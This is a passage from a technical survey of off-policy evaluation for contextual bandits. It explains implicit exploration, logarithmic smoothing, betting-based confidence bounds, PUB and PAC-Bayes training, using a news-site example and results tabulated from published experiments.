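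A later correction narrowed the result further. The original proof assumed that the weighted rewards could only rise when the weights rose, but the logged action determines both the weight and the reward. The corrected proof requires "one-hot" rewards, meaning that in each context one action always earns 1 and all the others always earn 0. Classification data meet this condition, and Kuzborskij and colleagues report that their experimental results stand. The news site doesn't meet it, because visitors may click on any of the three articles or on none.

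### Adding a constant to the denominator

The second remedy leaves the sum of the weights alone and changes π0's probabilities. Implicit exploration adds a constant γ to each of them:

V̂_γ(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / ( π0(aᵢ|xᵢ) + γ ) · rᵢ

where rᵢ is the logged reward. No weight can now exceed 1/γ. With γ = 0.016, the weight on article C falls from 100 to about 39, while A's barely changes. The name comes from online learning, where the added constant has a similar effect to mixing some random exploration into π0. Gabbianelli, Papini and Neu (2022), in *Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback*, used the estimator for its pessimism, which, as with clipping, depends on rewards being positive.

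Kuzborskij and colleagues had already used this estimator with an empirical Bernstein bound as a baseline in their experiments. Choosing policies by this bound gave average rewards of only 0.71 to 0.90 on the synthetic data, depending on the size of the log. *Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right* (Gabbianelli, Neu and Papini, 2023) kept the estimator and replaced the bound.

They started from an asymmetry that Bernstein's inequality ignores. Weighted rewards are never negative, so one lucky click with a huge weight can push an estimate far above the true value, but no single record can push it far below. The regret argument from 2020 to 2022 needs protection against overestimates for every candidate, and against underestimates only for the best one. Gabbianelli and colleagues therefore bounded the two errors separately. For m policies, with probability at least 1 − δ, all of them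 satisfy

V̂_γ(π) − V(π) ≤ ln(m/δ) / ( 2γn )

The right-hand side is the same for every policy, so subtracting it from the estimates to get valid lower bounds doesn't change the ranking. Only γ makes the choice of policy pessimistic. A standard classification solver can train a policy on this objective in a single call, as with the pseudo-loss of Wang and colleagues.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most

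ln(2m/δ) / (γn) + 2γ · C_γ(π*), where C_γ(π) = E [ Σₐ π(a|x) · r(x,a) / ( π0(a|x) + γ ) ]

and r(x,a) is the mean reward. The bound for the pseudo-loss contains a term that grows without limit as π0's smallest probability approaches zero. This one has no such term. It also shrinks when rewards are rare. If every article has a click rate of 1 per cent, C_γ is a hundredth of what it would be if every showing earned a click.

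The bound grows in proportion to the coverage measure C_γ(π*), although growth with its square root should be possible. This requires setting γ according to how well the log covers the best policy, which is unknown in advance. Gabbianelli and colleagues show that giving each policy its own γ also achieves the square root, but the margins then differ between policies and a single call to the solver is no longer enough.

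Their experiments used Letter, a dataset of a million examples with 26 labels, and behaviour policies that ranged from nearly uniform to nearly deterministic. Implicit exploration performed well for most values of γ. The pseudo-loss was much more sensitive to its penalty strength β, because some of π0's probabilities were as low as 10^(−100) and even a tiny β produced a huge penalty. When the researchers reversed the behaviour policies so that they favoured bad actions, implicit exploration did worse as γ grew, because a larger γ keeps the chosen policy closer to π0.

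Setting a minimum for π0's probabilities, an older form of clipping, gave almost identical results. Aouali, Brunel and colleagues (2024), in *Unified PAC-Bayesian Study of Pessimism for Offline Policy Learning*, likewise found that standard ways of limiting large weights work well.

### Taking logarithms

Sakhi and colleagues didn't start from a particular estimator. They derived a bound for a whole family of estimators and looked for the member with the tightest one. The result, logarithmic smoothing (LS), estimates risk as

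R̂_λ(π) = −( 1 / (λn) ) Σᵢ ln( 1 − λ wᵢ cᵢ )

where wᵢ is a record's importance weight, cᵢ its cost and λ a positive constant. In terms of value, a click with weight w counts as ln(1 + λw)/λ instead of w. With λ = 0.032, a click on article A counts as 1.09, a click on B as 9.5 and a click on C as 45, compared with importance weights of 1.11, 11.1 and 100. The credit for a click keeps rising with its weight, but ever more slowly.

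The proof of the bound is short. Costs are never positive, so each term 1 − λwᵢcᵢ is at least 1. IPS is unbiased when the log covers π, so the average of wᵢcᵢ is R(π) and the average of each term is 1 − λR(π). The rounds are independent, which makes the expectation of the product equal to the product of the expectations:

E [ Πᵢ ( 1 − λ wᵢ cᵢ ) ] = ( 1 − λR(π) )ⁿ

Markov's inequality says that a non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

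Πᵢ ( 1 − λ wᵢ cᵢ ) ≤ ( 1 − λR(π) )ⁿ / δ

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Dividing by −λn reverses the inequality and gives

−(1/λ) ln( 1 − λR(π) ) ≤ R̂_λ(π) + ln(1/δ) / (λn)

Call the right-hand side u. Solving for the risk gives the LS bound:

R(π) ≤ ( 1 − e^(−λu) ) / λ ≤ u

The largest weight does not appear in the bound, because Markov's inequality uses only an average. The bound also holds without full coverage, when π takes actions that π0 never takes. The average of wᵢcᵢ is then higher than R(π), which keeps the average product below the maximum the proof allows.

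For a list of m policies, the union bound replaces δ with δ/m. The added term is the same for every policy, as with implicit exploration, so selecting by the bound means choosing the policy with the lowest R̂_λ. This requires only the logged probabilities of the actions π0 took. Kuzborskij's method and the pseudo-loss also require the probabilities of the actions it did not take.

### Choosing λ

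A large λ shrinks the credit for heavily weighted clicks and therefore adds bias. A small λ reduces the bias but inflates ln(1/δ)/(λn), the allowance for chance. As λ approaches zero, the estimate becomes plain IPS and the allowance becomes infinite. Sakhi and colleagues express the trade-off through

S_λ(π) = E [ (wc)² / ( 1 − λwc ) ]

The bias of the LS estimate is at most λS_λ(π), and its variance is at most S_λ(π)/n. The variance is also at most 1/(λn), so it stays finite however large the weights become.

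The table shows the effect using lower bounds on value computed from the news site's log, with δ = 0.05 shared among the three policies.

| λ | Always A | Always B | Always C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | −0.86 | −0.77 | −0.75 | C |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.08 | B |
| 0.032 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.19 | B |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.13 | A |

LS selects B for any λ between about 0.004 and 0.044. The third row uses λ = 1/√n, as Sakhi and colleagues did in their evaluation and selection experiments. With the larger value suggested by their regret guarantee, √(2 ln(2m/δ)/n), which is about 0.098 here, LS selects A. Both values are reasonable, so the selection of B is partly luck.

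The site can't pick the best row of the table either, because the proof requires λ to be fixed before anyone looks at the log. It could try k values if it divided δ by k, which would add ln k to the numerator of the allowance. Betting methods, covered in the next section, set λ automatically as they process the data.

### Clipping and implicit exploration as looser versions

The LS bound also explains when clipping is the right thing to do. For any y ≥ 0, ln(1 + y) is at least y − y²/2. Applying this to each term of the LS bound gives a bound that uses only the first two powers of the weighted costs:

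R(π) ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ ( hᵢ + (λ/2) hᵢ² ) + ln(1/δ) / (λn)

Here hᵢ can be any number from the weighted cost wᵢcᵢ to zero. Moving hᵢ towards zero gives up some credit for a click but reduces the squared penalty. The sum hᵢ + (λ/2)hᵢ² is lowest at hᵢ = −1/λ, so the best choice is to leave wᵢcᵢ unchanged if it lies above that point and otherwise to set hᵢ to −1/λ.

When costs are either −1 or 0, this rule is ordinary clipping with M = 1/λ. With other costs the two differ, because the optimal rule caps the product of weight and cost, while ordinary clipping caps the weight before multiplying. For example, if a record has weight 50 and cost −0.1 and the cap is 20, ordinary clipping changes the weighted cost from −5 to −2, while the optimal rule leaves it at −5. The bound that uses the full logarithm always improves when hᵢ is lower, so the best hᵢ is the raw weighted cost and clipping is unnecessary.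 Sakhi and colleagues proved that for every λ the LS bound is at least as tight as the second-moment bound with its optimal clipping.

The comparison with implicit exploration is just as direct. With γ = λ/2 the two methods make the same allowance for chance, and LS is tighter for two main reasons. First, ln(1 + y) is at least y/(1 + y/2), and the gap widens as y grows. Replacing the logarithm with this fraction changes each LS term into

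π c / ( π0 − (λ/2) π c )

Second, −πc is at most 1, so replacing it with 1 in the denominator can only loosen the bound further, and it turns the expression into implicit exploration. The first step loosens the bound most when λw is large. For example, the credit for a click on C is 45 under LS and 39 under implicit exploration. The second step loosens the bound when the target policy spreads its choices, since π is then well below 1. The LS bound is also slightly tighter because the last step of its proof solves for the risk exactly.

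Gabbianelli and colleagues use the same logarithm as LS in an intermediate step of their proof. They bound each adjusted reward by ln(1 + 2γwr)/(2γ), which is the LS credit with λ = 2γ, and then apply Markov's inequality.

### Regret of the selected policy

Selecting the policy with the lowest LS estimate has, with probability at least 1 − δ, a regret of at most

λ S_λ(π*) + 2 ln(2m/δ) / (λn)

The argument uses the same three-term split as before. The upper bound on risk must hold for all m policies, but S_λ appears only for the best one. S_λ is never larger than the corresponding measure for implicit exploration, so the guarantee is at least as good. If λ falls in proportion to 1/√n, so does the guarantee.

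This guarantee is still useful only for large logs. For the news site with λ = 1/√n and δ = 0.05, it limits regret to about 0.45 after 1,000 visits, but even the worst possible choice has a regret of only 0.18. The limit falls to about 0.05 after 100,000 visits.

The guarantee also improves little when π0 is already excellent. *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (2025) points out that, in the version of LS used in training, the term corresponding to S_λ stays above zero even if π0 is optimal. The guarantee therefore cannot reach the 1/n rate that Rashidinejad and colleagues proved for logs from such a policy.

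Sakhi and colleagues describe their rule as minimax optimal because its regret matches known lower bounds for pessimistic methods. Gabbianelli and colleagues, however, call the optimality of pessimism "a contentious topic", citing the results of Xiao and colleagues.

### How tight the bounds are

The relative radius of a bound U is |U/R − 1|, its distance from the true risk R as a share of that risk. A radius of 0 means the bound is exact, and a radius of 1 means it guarantees no reward. Sakhi and colleagues measured this radius on classification data converted to bandit data, like Kuzborskij's. They added noise by rewarding the correct label with probability 1 − ε and every other label with probability ε.

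The table gives the results for ε = 0.2 on kropt, a dataset with 18 labels. A faulty policy collected the log, and the target was an almost deterministic ideal policy with a value of about 0.80.

| Logged rounds | Efron–Stein | Empirical Bernstein with clipping | Implicit exploration | Second moment with clipping | LS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1.000 | 0.917 | 0.373 | 0.364 | 0.362 |
| 1,024 | 0.794 | 0.554 | 0.226 | 0.240 | 0.213 |
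| 4,096 | 0.472 | 0.327 | 0.126 | 0.147 | 0.117 |
| 16,384 | 0.257 | 0.138 | 0.041 | 0.049 | 0.035 |

With 256 rounds, LS guarantees a value of about 0.51, implicit exploration 0.50 and the Bernstein bound 0.07, while the Efron–Stein bound guarantees nothing. With 16,384 rounds, LS and implicit exploration both guarantee about 0.77, the Bernstein bound 0.69 and the Efron–Stein bound 0.59. Most of the improvement therefore comes from abandoning Bernstein's inequality. Moving from implicit exploration to LS adds less than 0.01 at either number of rounds.

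The gap over Bernstein depends partly on the choice of the cap M. If M is √n, the counterpart of λ = 1/√n, the range term alone is about 0.54 after 256 rounds with δ = 0.05. A lower cap would reduce this term but increase bias. The Efron–Stein bound was also at a disadvantage because its corrected theorem doesn't cover noisy rewards, which aren't one-hot.

Sakhi and colleagues repeated the comparison in about 500 scenarios built from 11 datasets. LS had the lowest average radius on every dataset, from 0.573 on one with 336 examples to 0.060 on kropt, which has 28,056. Its advantage over implicit exploration grew as the target policies became more random, as the theory predicts. For the most nearly deterministic targets, the average radius was 0.308 for LS and 0.332 for implicit exploration. For the most random targets, it was 0.323 for LS and 0.432 for implicit exploration.

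These radii would not apply to a site with a low click rate, because the target policy on kropt earned a reward in about 80 per cent of rounds. If a policy earns clicks on 1 per cent of visits and λ is 1/√n, the allowance for chance alone exceeds the policy's value until the log has about 90,000 rounds. A larger λ would help, since rare clicks also reduce the variance.

### Choosing among four policies

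Sakhi and colleagues tested whether tighter bounds lead to better policy choices. They gave each selection rule four candidates: the faulty policy π0 that had collected the log, an ideal policy, and two policies trained on part of the logged data, one by IPS and one by self-normalised IPS. They used 11 datasets with ten random seeds each, for a total of 110 scenarios.

| Selection rule | Worse than π0 | Neither worse than π0 nor the best | Best policy |
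|---|---|---|---|
| IPS estimate | 11 | 24 | 75 |
| Self-normalised estimate | 10 | 15 | 85 |
| Efron–Stein bound | 0 | 110 | 0 |
| Empirical Bernstein bound | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Second-moment bound | 0 | 75 | 35 |
| Implicit exploration | 0 | 30 | 80 |
| LS | 0 | 24 | 86 |

Both point estimates chose a policy worse than π0 in about a tenth of the scenarios, and the pessimistic rules never did. These mistakes all occurred on datasets with fewer than 1,500 examples. LS found the best policy about as often as the self-normalised estimate did, so its advantage was in avoiding bad choices.

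The middle column doesn't distinguish between choosing a better policy and keeping π0, so a rule can have a clean record without ever changing the policy. The bound for π0 is tight because all its weights are 1, so loose bounds for every alternative can be enough to keep it. This probably explains the Efron–Stein result, since that bound did very well when Kuzborskij and colleagues left π0, the behaviour policy, off their list of candidates. The Bernstein rule found the best policy in all ten runs on kropt, the largest dataset, and in none on the other ten datasets.

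A failure rate of 2 or 3 per cent could also produce no failures in 110 scenarios, and runs on the same dataset aren't fully independent. The larger limitation is that all the logs, here and in the other two papers, came from relabelled classification data. Each context had one clearly best label, the experimenters knew π0's probabilities exactly, and one candidate was ideal by construction. A company's candidates are usually much closer in performance, so the best is harder to identify.

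### Tightness and conservatism on the news site

The table shows how the bounds change a decision based on the site's log of 1,000 visits, where article B is the best choice. It uses δ = 0.05 for the three policies together and λ = 1/√n, with γ = λ/2 for implicit exploration.

| Score | Always A | Always B | Always C | Choice | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPS estimate | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | C | 0.18 |
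| Empirical Bernstein bound | 0.43 | 0.23 | −1.23 | A | 0.08 |
| Second-moment bound | 0.36 | 0.37 | −0.02 | B | 0 |
| Implicit exploration bound | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.14 | B | 0 |
| LS bound | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.19 | B | 0 |

The Bernstein margin for B is 0.37, so that rule rejects a good policy with reasonably good support in the log. The LS margin for B is 0.21, which is small enough not to cancel out B's higher click rate. An overly loose bound protects the site from C but also makes it give up B.

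Yet the LS bound isn't always tighter than the Bernstein bound. For "always A", the LS bound is 0.36 and the Bernstein bound is 0.43. All of A's weights are 1.11, so Bernstein's range term is tiny, and its variance term adapts to A's small variance. The LS allowance for chance is 0.13 for all three policies. A λ of about 0.18 would raise A's LS bound to 0.45, while no λ would raise B's above 0.40. If the site had fixed the best λ for each policy in advance, every bound would have been at least as tight, and the rule would have chosen A.

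Tightening all the bounds can therefore lead to a worse choice. The regret guarantee depends on the bound for the best policy, and tightening the bound for a mediocre policy only makes that policy more likely to be chosen. However, a company that wants to promise a minimum level of performance is better off with A's bound of 0.45 than with B's bound of 0.39.

This log was also favourable to LS. If the site collected many logs of 1,000 visits each, LS would choose B in slightly more than half of them and A in nearly all the rest. The chosen policies would be worth about 0.54 on average, about the same as with IPS. IPS would choose B more often, but it would also choose C in about one log in six, while LS would almost never choose C. The Bernstein rule would choose A nearly every time, for an average of 0.50.

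None of these bounds proves that a new policy is better than the incumbent, π0. The lower bound of 0.39 for B is well below the 0.511 clicks per visit that π0 averaged in the log, so a company that requires proof before switching would keep π0 and collect more data. Suppose it waits for 20,000 visits and the observed click rates stay the same. With δ now divided among four bounds, the LS lower bound for B is about 0.55 and Hoeffding's upper bound for π0 is about 0.52, which justifies switching to B.

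By then the Bernstein bound for B has reached about 0.54 and would justify it too, but LS does so with less data. In the earlier certification example, LS with λ = 1/√n needs about 6,200 visits, compared with about 11,000 for the Bernstein bound.

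## Confidence bounds from betting, 2020–2025

LS requires the analyst to choose λ before seeing the log, and with λ = 1/√n its guarantee holds only for a log whose length n was fixed in advance. Bounds based on betting can remove both restrictions.

### A bet against a claimed value

Suppose someone claims that a policy is worth ν clicks per visit. A gambler who doubts this starts with one unit of money and stakes a share b of her wealth on each logged visit. Let Y be the visit's weighted reward, meaning its importance weight times its reward. The stake pays back Y/ν times its size and she keeps the rest as cash, so her wealth after n visits is

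Wₙ(ν) = Πᵢ ( 1 − b + b · Yᵢ / ν )

If the claim is true and the log covers the policy, Y averages ν, so her bet breaks even on average and her expected wealth stays at 1. She loses on average if the policy is worth less than ν, and can expect a profit only if it is worth more.

Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a gambler who starts with 1 and cannot go into debt has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ in a fair or unfavourable game. Large winnings are therefore evidence that the game favours her. To see why the bound holds, suppose she stops as soon as she reaches 1/δ. No stopping rule makes such a game profitable, so her expected wealth is still at most 1. If she reached 1/δ with a probability above δ, her expected wealth would be more than 1.

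With δ = 0.05, the gambler rejects any value of ν for which her starting wealth of 1 grows to more than 1/δ = 20. Her wealth is lower for higher values of ν because each click pays less. The lower bound is the value of ν at which her wealth is exactly 1/δ.

The bettor tests the policy "always B" on the news site's log with a stake of b = 0.02. If the claimed value is 0.30, each click on B multiplies her wealth by 1.72, and each visit without one multiplies it by 0.98. She has about 27,000 after 54 such clicks in 1,000 visits, but only about 6 if the claimed value is 0.45. Her wealth is 20 at a claimed value of ν = 0.42, which is the 95 per cent lower bound for this one policy.

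Any stake chosen in advance gives a valid bound, but a poorly chosen stake gives a loose bound. With b = 0.001 she wins too little from each click, and the bound is 0.14. With b = 0.2 she loses a fifth of her wealth on every visit without a click on B, and the bound is 0.04.

### Empirical likelihood and hindsight

Betting entered off-policy evaluation through empirical likelihood, an older statistical method. In *Empirical Likelihood for Contextual Bandits*, Karampatziakis, Langford and Mineiro (2019) considered all probability distributions over pairs of weights and rewards in which the weights average 1. For each possible policy value, they found the distribution with that value that made the logged data most probable. Their interval contains the values for which this probability is not much lower than the maximum over all the distributions.

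These distributions can include an extreme weight that is not in the log. The lower bound therefore stays below 1 even if every logged reward is 1, and the interval can be informative when the log has fewer records than the largest weight.

The cutoff for "much less probable" comes from an approximation that becomes exact only as the log grows. On 40 datasets with 60 evaluations each, the 95 per cent intervals contained the true value 97.5 per cent of the time on average, compared with 91.2 per cent for intervals from a normal approximation. Intervals from a binomial method contained it 99.6 per cent of the time but were typically almost three times as wide.

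Later evidence was less favourable. In *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds*, Ryu, Kwon, Koppe and Jun (2025) point out that the experiments of Kuzborskij and colleagues showed coverage failures for this method. The two findings are compatible, since an average over 40 datasets can hide failures on some of them, and the approximation gives no guarantee for a short log. *Bayesian Inference of Contextual Bandit Policies via Empirical Likelihood* (2026) uses the same method for Bayesian inference about policies.

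To compute the interval, one maximises the following sum over two numbers, β and τ:

Σᵢ ln( 1 + β(wᵢ − 1) + τ(wᵢrᵢ − ν) )

Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021), in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, recognised this sum as the logarithm of a gambler's wealth. The gambler bets β on the importance weights and τ on the weighted rewards. Maximising the sum lets her choose both stakes after seeing the whole log, so she can profit even when the claim is true. If each stake depends only on earlier visits, the game is fair again and Ville's inequality replaces the approximation.

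In 1,000 simulated sequences of 100,000 records each, the coverage of the resulting 95 per cent intervals approached 95 per cent from above, so the intervals were valid without being much wider than necessary. Betting on the weights as well as the rewards gave narrower intervals than the simpler bet on weighted rewards alone but, unlike that bet, requires a known maximum weight.

### Checking the log as it grows

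An ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. If an analyst finds the result inconclusive, collects more data and recalculates the interval, the stated guarantee no longer holds. For example, repeating an ordinary 5 per cent test at five evenly spaced points as the data come in gives about a 14 per cent chance of a false alarm.

Ville's inequality limits the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/δ, so the betting bound holds at every sample size at once. This gives a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. A site can recalculate the bound after every visit, stop when the result is good enough or continue for another month, and keep the highest lower bound reached so far.

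This lets the site check one policy repeatedly without a penalty, but if it searches among several policies, it still has to divide δ among them. If it revises a candidate after looking at the log, the gambler has to start again with 1 and bet only on later visits.

Karampatziakis and colleagues used confidence sequences for what they call gated deployment, in which the current policy keeps running while the analyst evaluates a candidate on the current policy's log. The gambler bets on the difference between the weighted reward and the logged reward, which averages to the candidate's gain over the current policy. The candidate replaces the current policy once the lower bound on this gain exceeds zero.

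In a test on images of handwritten digits, the candidate was better by about 0.17. With δ = 0.01, the lower bound crossed zero after 657 records. An online comparison needed 440, with 220 for each policy, but it would have exposed users to the candidate before anyone knew it was better. A gain of 0.17 is also large. On the news site, where B beats the current policy by 0.074, a gambler with the ideal stake and δ = 0.05 would need about 5,900 visits.

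*Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to behaviour policies that change during logging. An online algorithm can adjust its action probabilities after every visit, as long as the log records them and every action the target policy may take has a positive probability. The second condition excludes algorithms that always take the action with the highest upper confidence bound, because they give every other action a probability of zero.

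The bounds of Waudby-Smith and colleagues, like the LS bound, need no maximum weight. The researchers suggest stakes that shrink as the log grows and as the observed variance rises, capped at between a quarter and three-quarters of the gambler's wealth. They also add a model that predicts rewards, as in the doubly robust estimator. Good predictions narrow the intervals on long logs. On short logs, the model can widen them because the corrected rewards can be negative and the gambler has to bet less to avoid debt. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) uses these confidence sequences to search for the best policy.

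### LS as a bet with λ fixed

The LS bound turns out to be a bet of the same kind. In terms of value, its proof shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Πᵢ ( 1 + λYᵢ ) / ( 1 + λV(π) ) ≤ 1/δ

Now replace V(π) with a claimed value ν and set b = λν/(1 + λν). Then 1 − b = 1/(1 + λν) and b/ν = λ/(1 + λν), so

1 − b + b · Y/ν = ( 1 + λY ) / ( 1 + λν )

Each factor in the LS proof is therefore the growth of the gambler's wealth on one visit. Finding the ν at which her wealth equals 1/δ gives exactly the LS bound of Sakhi and colleagues, including the last step that solves for the risk. With λ fixed, the stake b changes with the claim under test. For "always B" with λ = 0.032, the stake is about 1.2 per cent of her wealth when the claim under test is the lower bound of 0.39.

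LS can also be valid at every sample size, because Ville's inequality can replace Markov's in its proof. This works only if λ stays fixed as the log grows, because resetting λ to 1/√n after each visit would retroactively change all the earlier bets.

### PUB and the mixture over all bets

Ryu and colleagues remove the choice of λ with a method they call PUB, for "pessimism via semi-unbounded-coin-betting". The gambler divides her initial money among all stakes b between 0 and 1 and lets each portion grow or shrink separately. Her total wealth is the weighted average

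∫ Wₙ(ν; b) · p(b) db

where Wₙ(ν; b) is the wealth from always staking b, and p(b) is proportional to 1/√(b(1 − b)). An average of fair games is still fair, so Ville's inequality applies. PUB selects the candidate with the highest resulting lower bound.

This way of dividing money is Thomas Cover's universal portfolio, a 1991 method for investing in stocks. Cover and Ordentlich proved in 1996 that its wealth after n visits is at least that of the best single stake in hindsight divided by √(3.14(n + 1)). The natural logarithm of its wealth is therefore at most 4.0 below that of the best stake after 1,000 visits, and at most 7.5 below after a million. The time needed to compute the exact mixture grows with the square of the number of visits. In their experiments, Ryu and colleagues used a faster, slightly looser version that subtracts the maximum gap from the log wealth of the best single stake.

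Earlier betting papers proved that their bounds were valid, but Karampatziakis and colleagues left open how quickly the intervals narrow. For m candidates, Ryu and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − 2δ the regret of PUB is at most the larger of

√( 48 σ² F / n ) and 12 V(π*) F / n, where F = ln( m² √(3.14(n + 1)) / δ² )

Here σ² is the variance of the best policy's weighted reward, so the main term grows with that reward's standard deviation. The largest weight and the other candidates' variances don't appear.

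The corresponding guarantee for LS with λ proportional to 1/√n depends on the average squared weighted reward, without subtracting the mean. This average is much larger than the variance for a good policy close to π0. If every weight is 1 and 90 per cent of visits end in a click, the variance is 0.09 and the average square is 0.9. For "always B" the two are close, at 6.1 and 6.4, so the improvement there has to come from choosing the stake automatically.

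That improvement can be smaller than the loss from using the mixture. Ryu and colleagues also prove a sharper limit for large logs. For the news site, this limit is about 0.06 after 100,000 visits with an overall failure rate of 0.05, compared with about 0.05 for LS. The lower bounds from the log of 1,000 visits show the same trade-off. In these bounds, PUB is the faster version, and the three policies share δ = 0.05.

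| Bound | Always A | Always B | Always C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.43 | 0.23 | −1.23 | A |
| LS with λ = 1/√n | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.19 | B |
| PUB | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.09 | A |

PUB adapts to A's small variance as well as the Bernstein bound does, and it is much tighter for B and C. But λ = 1/√n happens to suit B, so LS gives B a higher bound and picks the best article. In the earlier example, certification with PUB takes about 17,000 visits, which is more than with the Bernstein bound and nearly three times as many as with LS. PUB's bound remains valid if the site checks it after every visit, but this protection makes the bound looser, and a site that plans a single check doesn't need it.

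### Choosing among 48 trained policies

Ryu and colleagues compared PUB with LS and the empirical Bernstein bound on three classification datasets of a million examples each. They trained 48 policies, using six methods with eight parameter settings each, then used each rule to choose among them. They used 1, 10 or 100 per cent of the data, δ = 0.1 and 50 random seeds. The table shows the average percentage improvement over a policy trained by plain IPS.

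| Dataset | Share of data | LS | Empirical Bernstein | PUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PenDigits | 1% | 34.93 | 41.34 | 44.02 |
| PenDigits | 10% | 23.60 | 22.67 | 22.74 |
| PenDigits | 100% | 3.02 | 3.77 | 4.01 |
| SatImage | 1% | 30.88 | 33.76 | 36.14 |
| SatImage | 10% | 26.26 | 26.79 | 28.16 |
| SatImage | 100% | 17.84 | 17.68 | 16.35 |
| JPVowel | 1% | 40.60 | 44.58 | 44.51 |
| JPVowel | 10% | 27.30 | 27.84 | 28.59 |
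| JPVowel | 100% | 0.87 | 1.59 | 1.40 |

PUB had the highest average in five of the nine settings and was statistically tied with the best rule in the other four. More surprisingly, the Bernstein bound beat LS in seven settings, even though LS had much tighter bounds and found the best policy far more often in the 2024 experiments of Sakhi and colleagues.

The behaviour policies probably explain much of this reversal. Sakhi and colleagues used a faulty π0 that usually chose the wrong label in some contexts, so the best policy had to disagree with it there. Ryu and colleagues used the good π0 of Wang and colleagues, a trained classifier with 10 per cent random exploration. Heavily penalising disagreement with π0 hurts when π0 is faulty, but helps when π0 is good and many candidates that disagree with it are worse.

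The candidate policies also differed. Sakhi and colleagues included π0, which a rule with loose bounds could keep. The 48 policies were all deterministic classifiers with the same largest possible weight. If the Bernstein bound uses this common maximum, its range term is the same for every candidate and doesn't affect the ranking, so the bound can be loose and still rank policies well.

The size of the largest weight explains less. In the 2025 experiment, an action that π0 took only when exploring had a weight of 60 to 100, depending on the number of labels. In the 2024 selection test, weights on the kropt dataset could reach about 165. But the 2024 datasets were much smaller, so a few records with large weights had more influence and the Bernstein margins were wider.

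The choice of λ may also have put LS at a disadvantage. Sakhi and colleagues set λ to 1/√n, while the 2025 paper doesn't state its λ for LS in the selection test. A poorly chosen λ would weaken LS but wouldn't affect PUB, which is the practical argument for PUB.

Finally, Sakhi and colleagues measured success by counting good and bad choices, while Ryu and colleagues averaged the improvement. Ryu and colleagues estimated each policy's value by IPS, although the fully labelled datasets would have let them calculate it exactly. Their results support PUB as a good default when π0 is good and the right λ is unknown. They don't show how PUB performs with a faulty π0, or how often it avoids a policy worse than the incumbent.

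In a separate simulation of very heavy weights, Ryu and colleagues made one action ever rarer across an infinite list of contexts and ran 100 trials of 10,000 rounds. The Bernstein lower bound, which they computed without its range term, fell abruptly whenever a record with a huge weight arrived, because that record inflated the sample variance. The betting bound remained stable. The true variance is infinite for a policy that takes the rare action equally often in every context. PUB's lower bound is still valid in that case, but its regret guarantee doesn't apply.

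### Freezing

PUB is hard to use for training, because every change to the policy changes the best stake and the value at which the gambler's wealth reaches 1/δ. For training, Ryu and colleagues instead propose a family of simpler objectives that includes LS. One of them, which they call freezing, gives a record with weighted reward Y the credit

ln( 1 + λY ) / λ if λY ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise

LS reduces the credit for a large weighted reward, whereas freezing removes it entirely. With λ = 0.032, a click on article C counts as 45 under LS and 0 under freezing, while clicks on A and B count the same under both. With λ = 0.1, freezing also discards every click on B, the best article, and so removes all the evidence for it.

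Freezing never gives more credit than LS, so it is at least as pessimistic. Its regret bound has a larger penalty for the best policy's heavy records, up to twice that of LS. The bound also subtracts the credit that the objective withholds from the selected policy, and freezing withholds more. Either effect can be larger, so the theory doesn't determine which objective is better on a given log.

In the experiments, freezing consistently improved on LS when data were scarce and remained competitive with more data. Ryu and colleagues attribute this to lower variance, since freezing removes the few heavily weighted records that can dominate a short log.

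The good behaviour policy probably helped here as well. When a logged action matches the choice of a deterministic target policy, its weight is about 1.1 if it is also the top choice of π0's classifier, and 60 to 100 if π0 took it only by exploring. With λ = 0.03, freezing drops any record with a weighted reward above 33. A policy's estimate then leaves out its most successful departures from π0, so training favours imitating a classifier that was already good. Ryu and colleagues did not test freezing with a bad π0, where it would discard the evidence needed to improve on that policy.

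## Training a policy by minimising its guaranteed risk, 2018–2026

Training usually searches an infinite class of policies. The union bound guarantees nothing for such a class, because its allowance for m policies, ln(m/δ), grows without limit as m does. Rounding the parameters makes the class finite but still too large for the bound to be useful. For a network with a million parameters stored in 32 bits each, ln m is about 22 million. With λ = 1/√n, the LS allowance would stay above 1 until the log held roughly 500 trillion visits.

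A union bound doesn't have to treat all policies equally, however. Before seeing the log, the analyst can give each policy i a share pᵢ of the failure rate δ, as long as the shares add up to 1. The allowance for policy i then contains ln(1/δ) + ln(1/pᵢ), so it is smaller for policies she favoured in advance. PAC-Bayes (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), which grew out of a 1998 theorem by David McAllester, extends this idea to infinite classes.

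### A policy as a random choice of rule

PAC-Bayes describes a policy as a probability distribution Q over deterministic rules. A rule with parameters θ gives each action a score and takes the action with the highest score. On every visit, the system draws new parameters from Q and follows the resulting rule:

π_Q(a|x) = the probability that a rule drawn from Q takes action a in context x

In *PAC-Bayesian Offline Contextual Bandits With Guarantees*, Sakhi, Alquier and Chopin (2022) proved that every policy has this form if the set of rules is rich enough. For example, adding independent Gumbel noise to each action's score and choosing the action with the highest result reproduces the probabilities of POEM's policies exactly.

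The analyst fixes a distribution P, called the prior, before seeing the log, and chooses Q afterwards. The price of that choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to Q:

KL(Q‖P) = the average of ln( Q(θ) / P(θ) ) over parameters θ drawn from Q

The divergence is zero if Q equals P, and infinite if Q uses rules to which P gives no probability. In its simplest form, a PAC-Bayes bound states that with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

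R(π_Q) ≤ R̂(π_Q) + ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ) / (λn)

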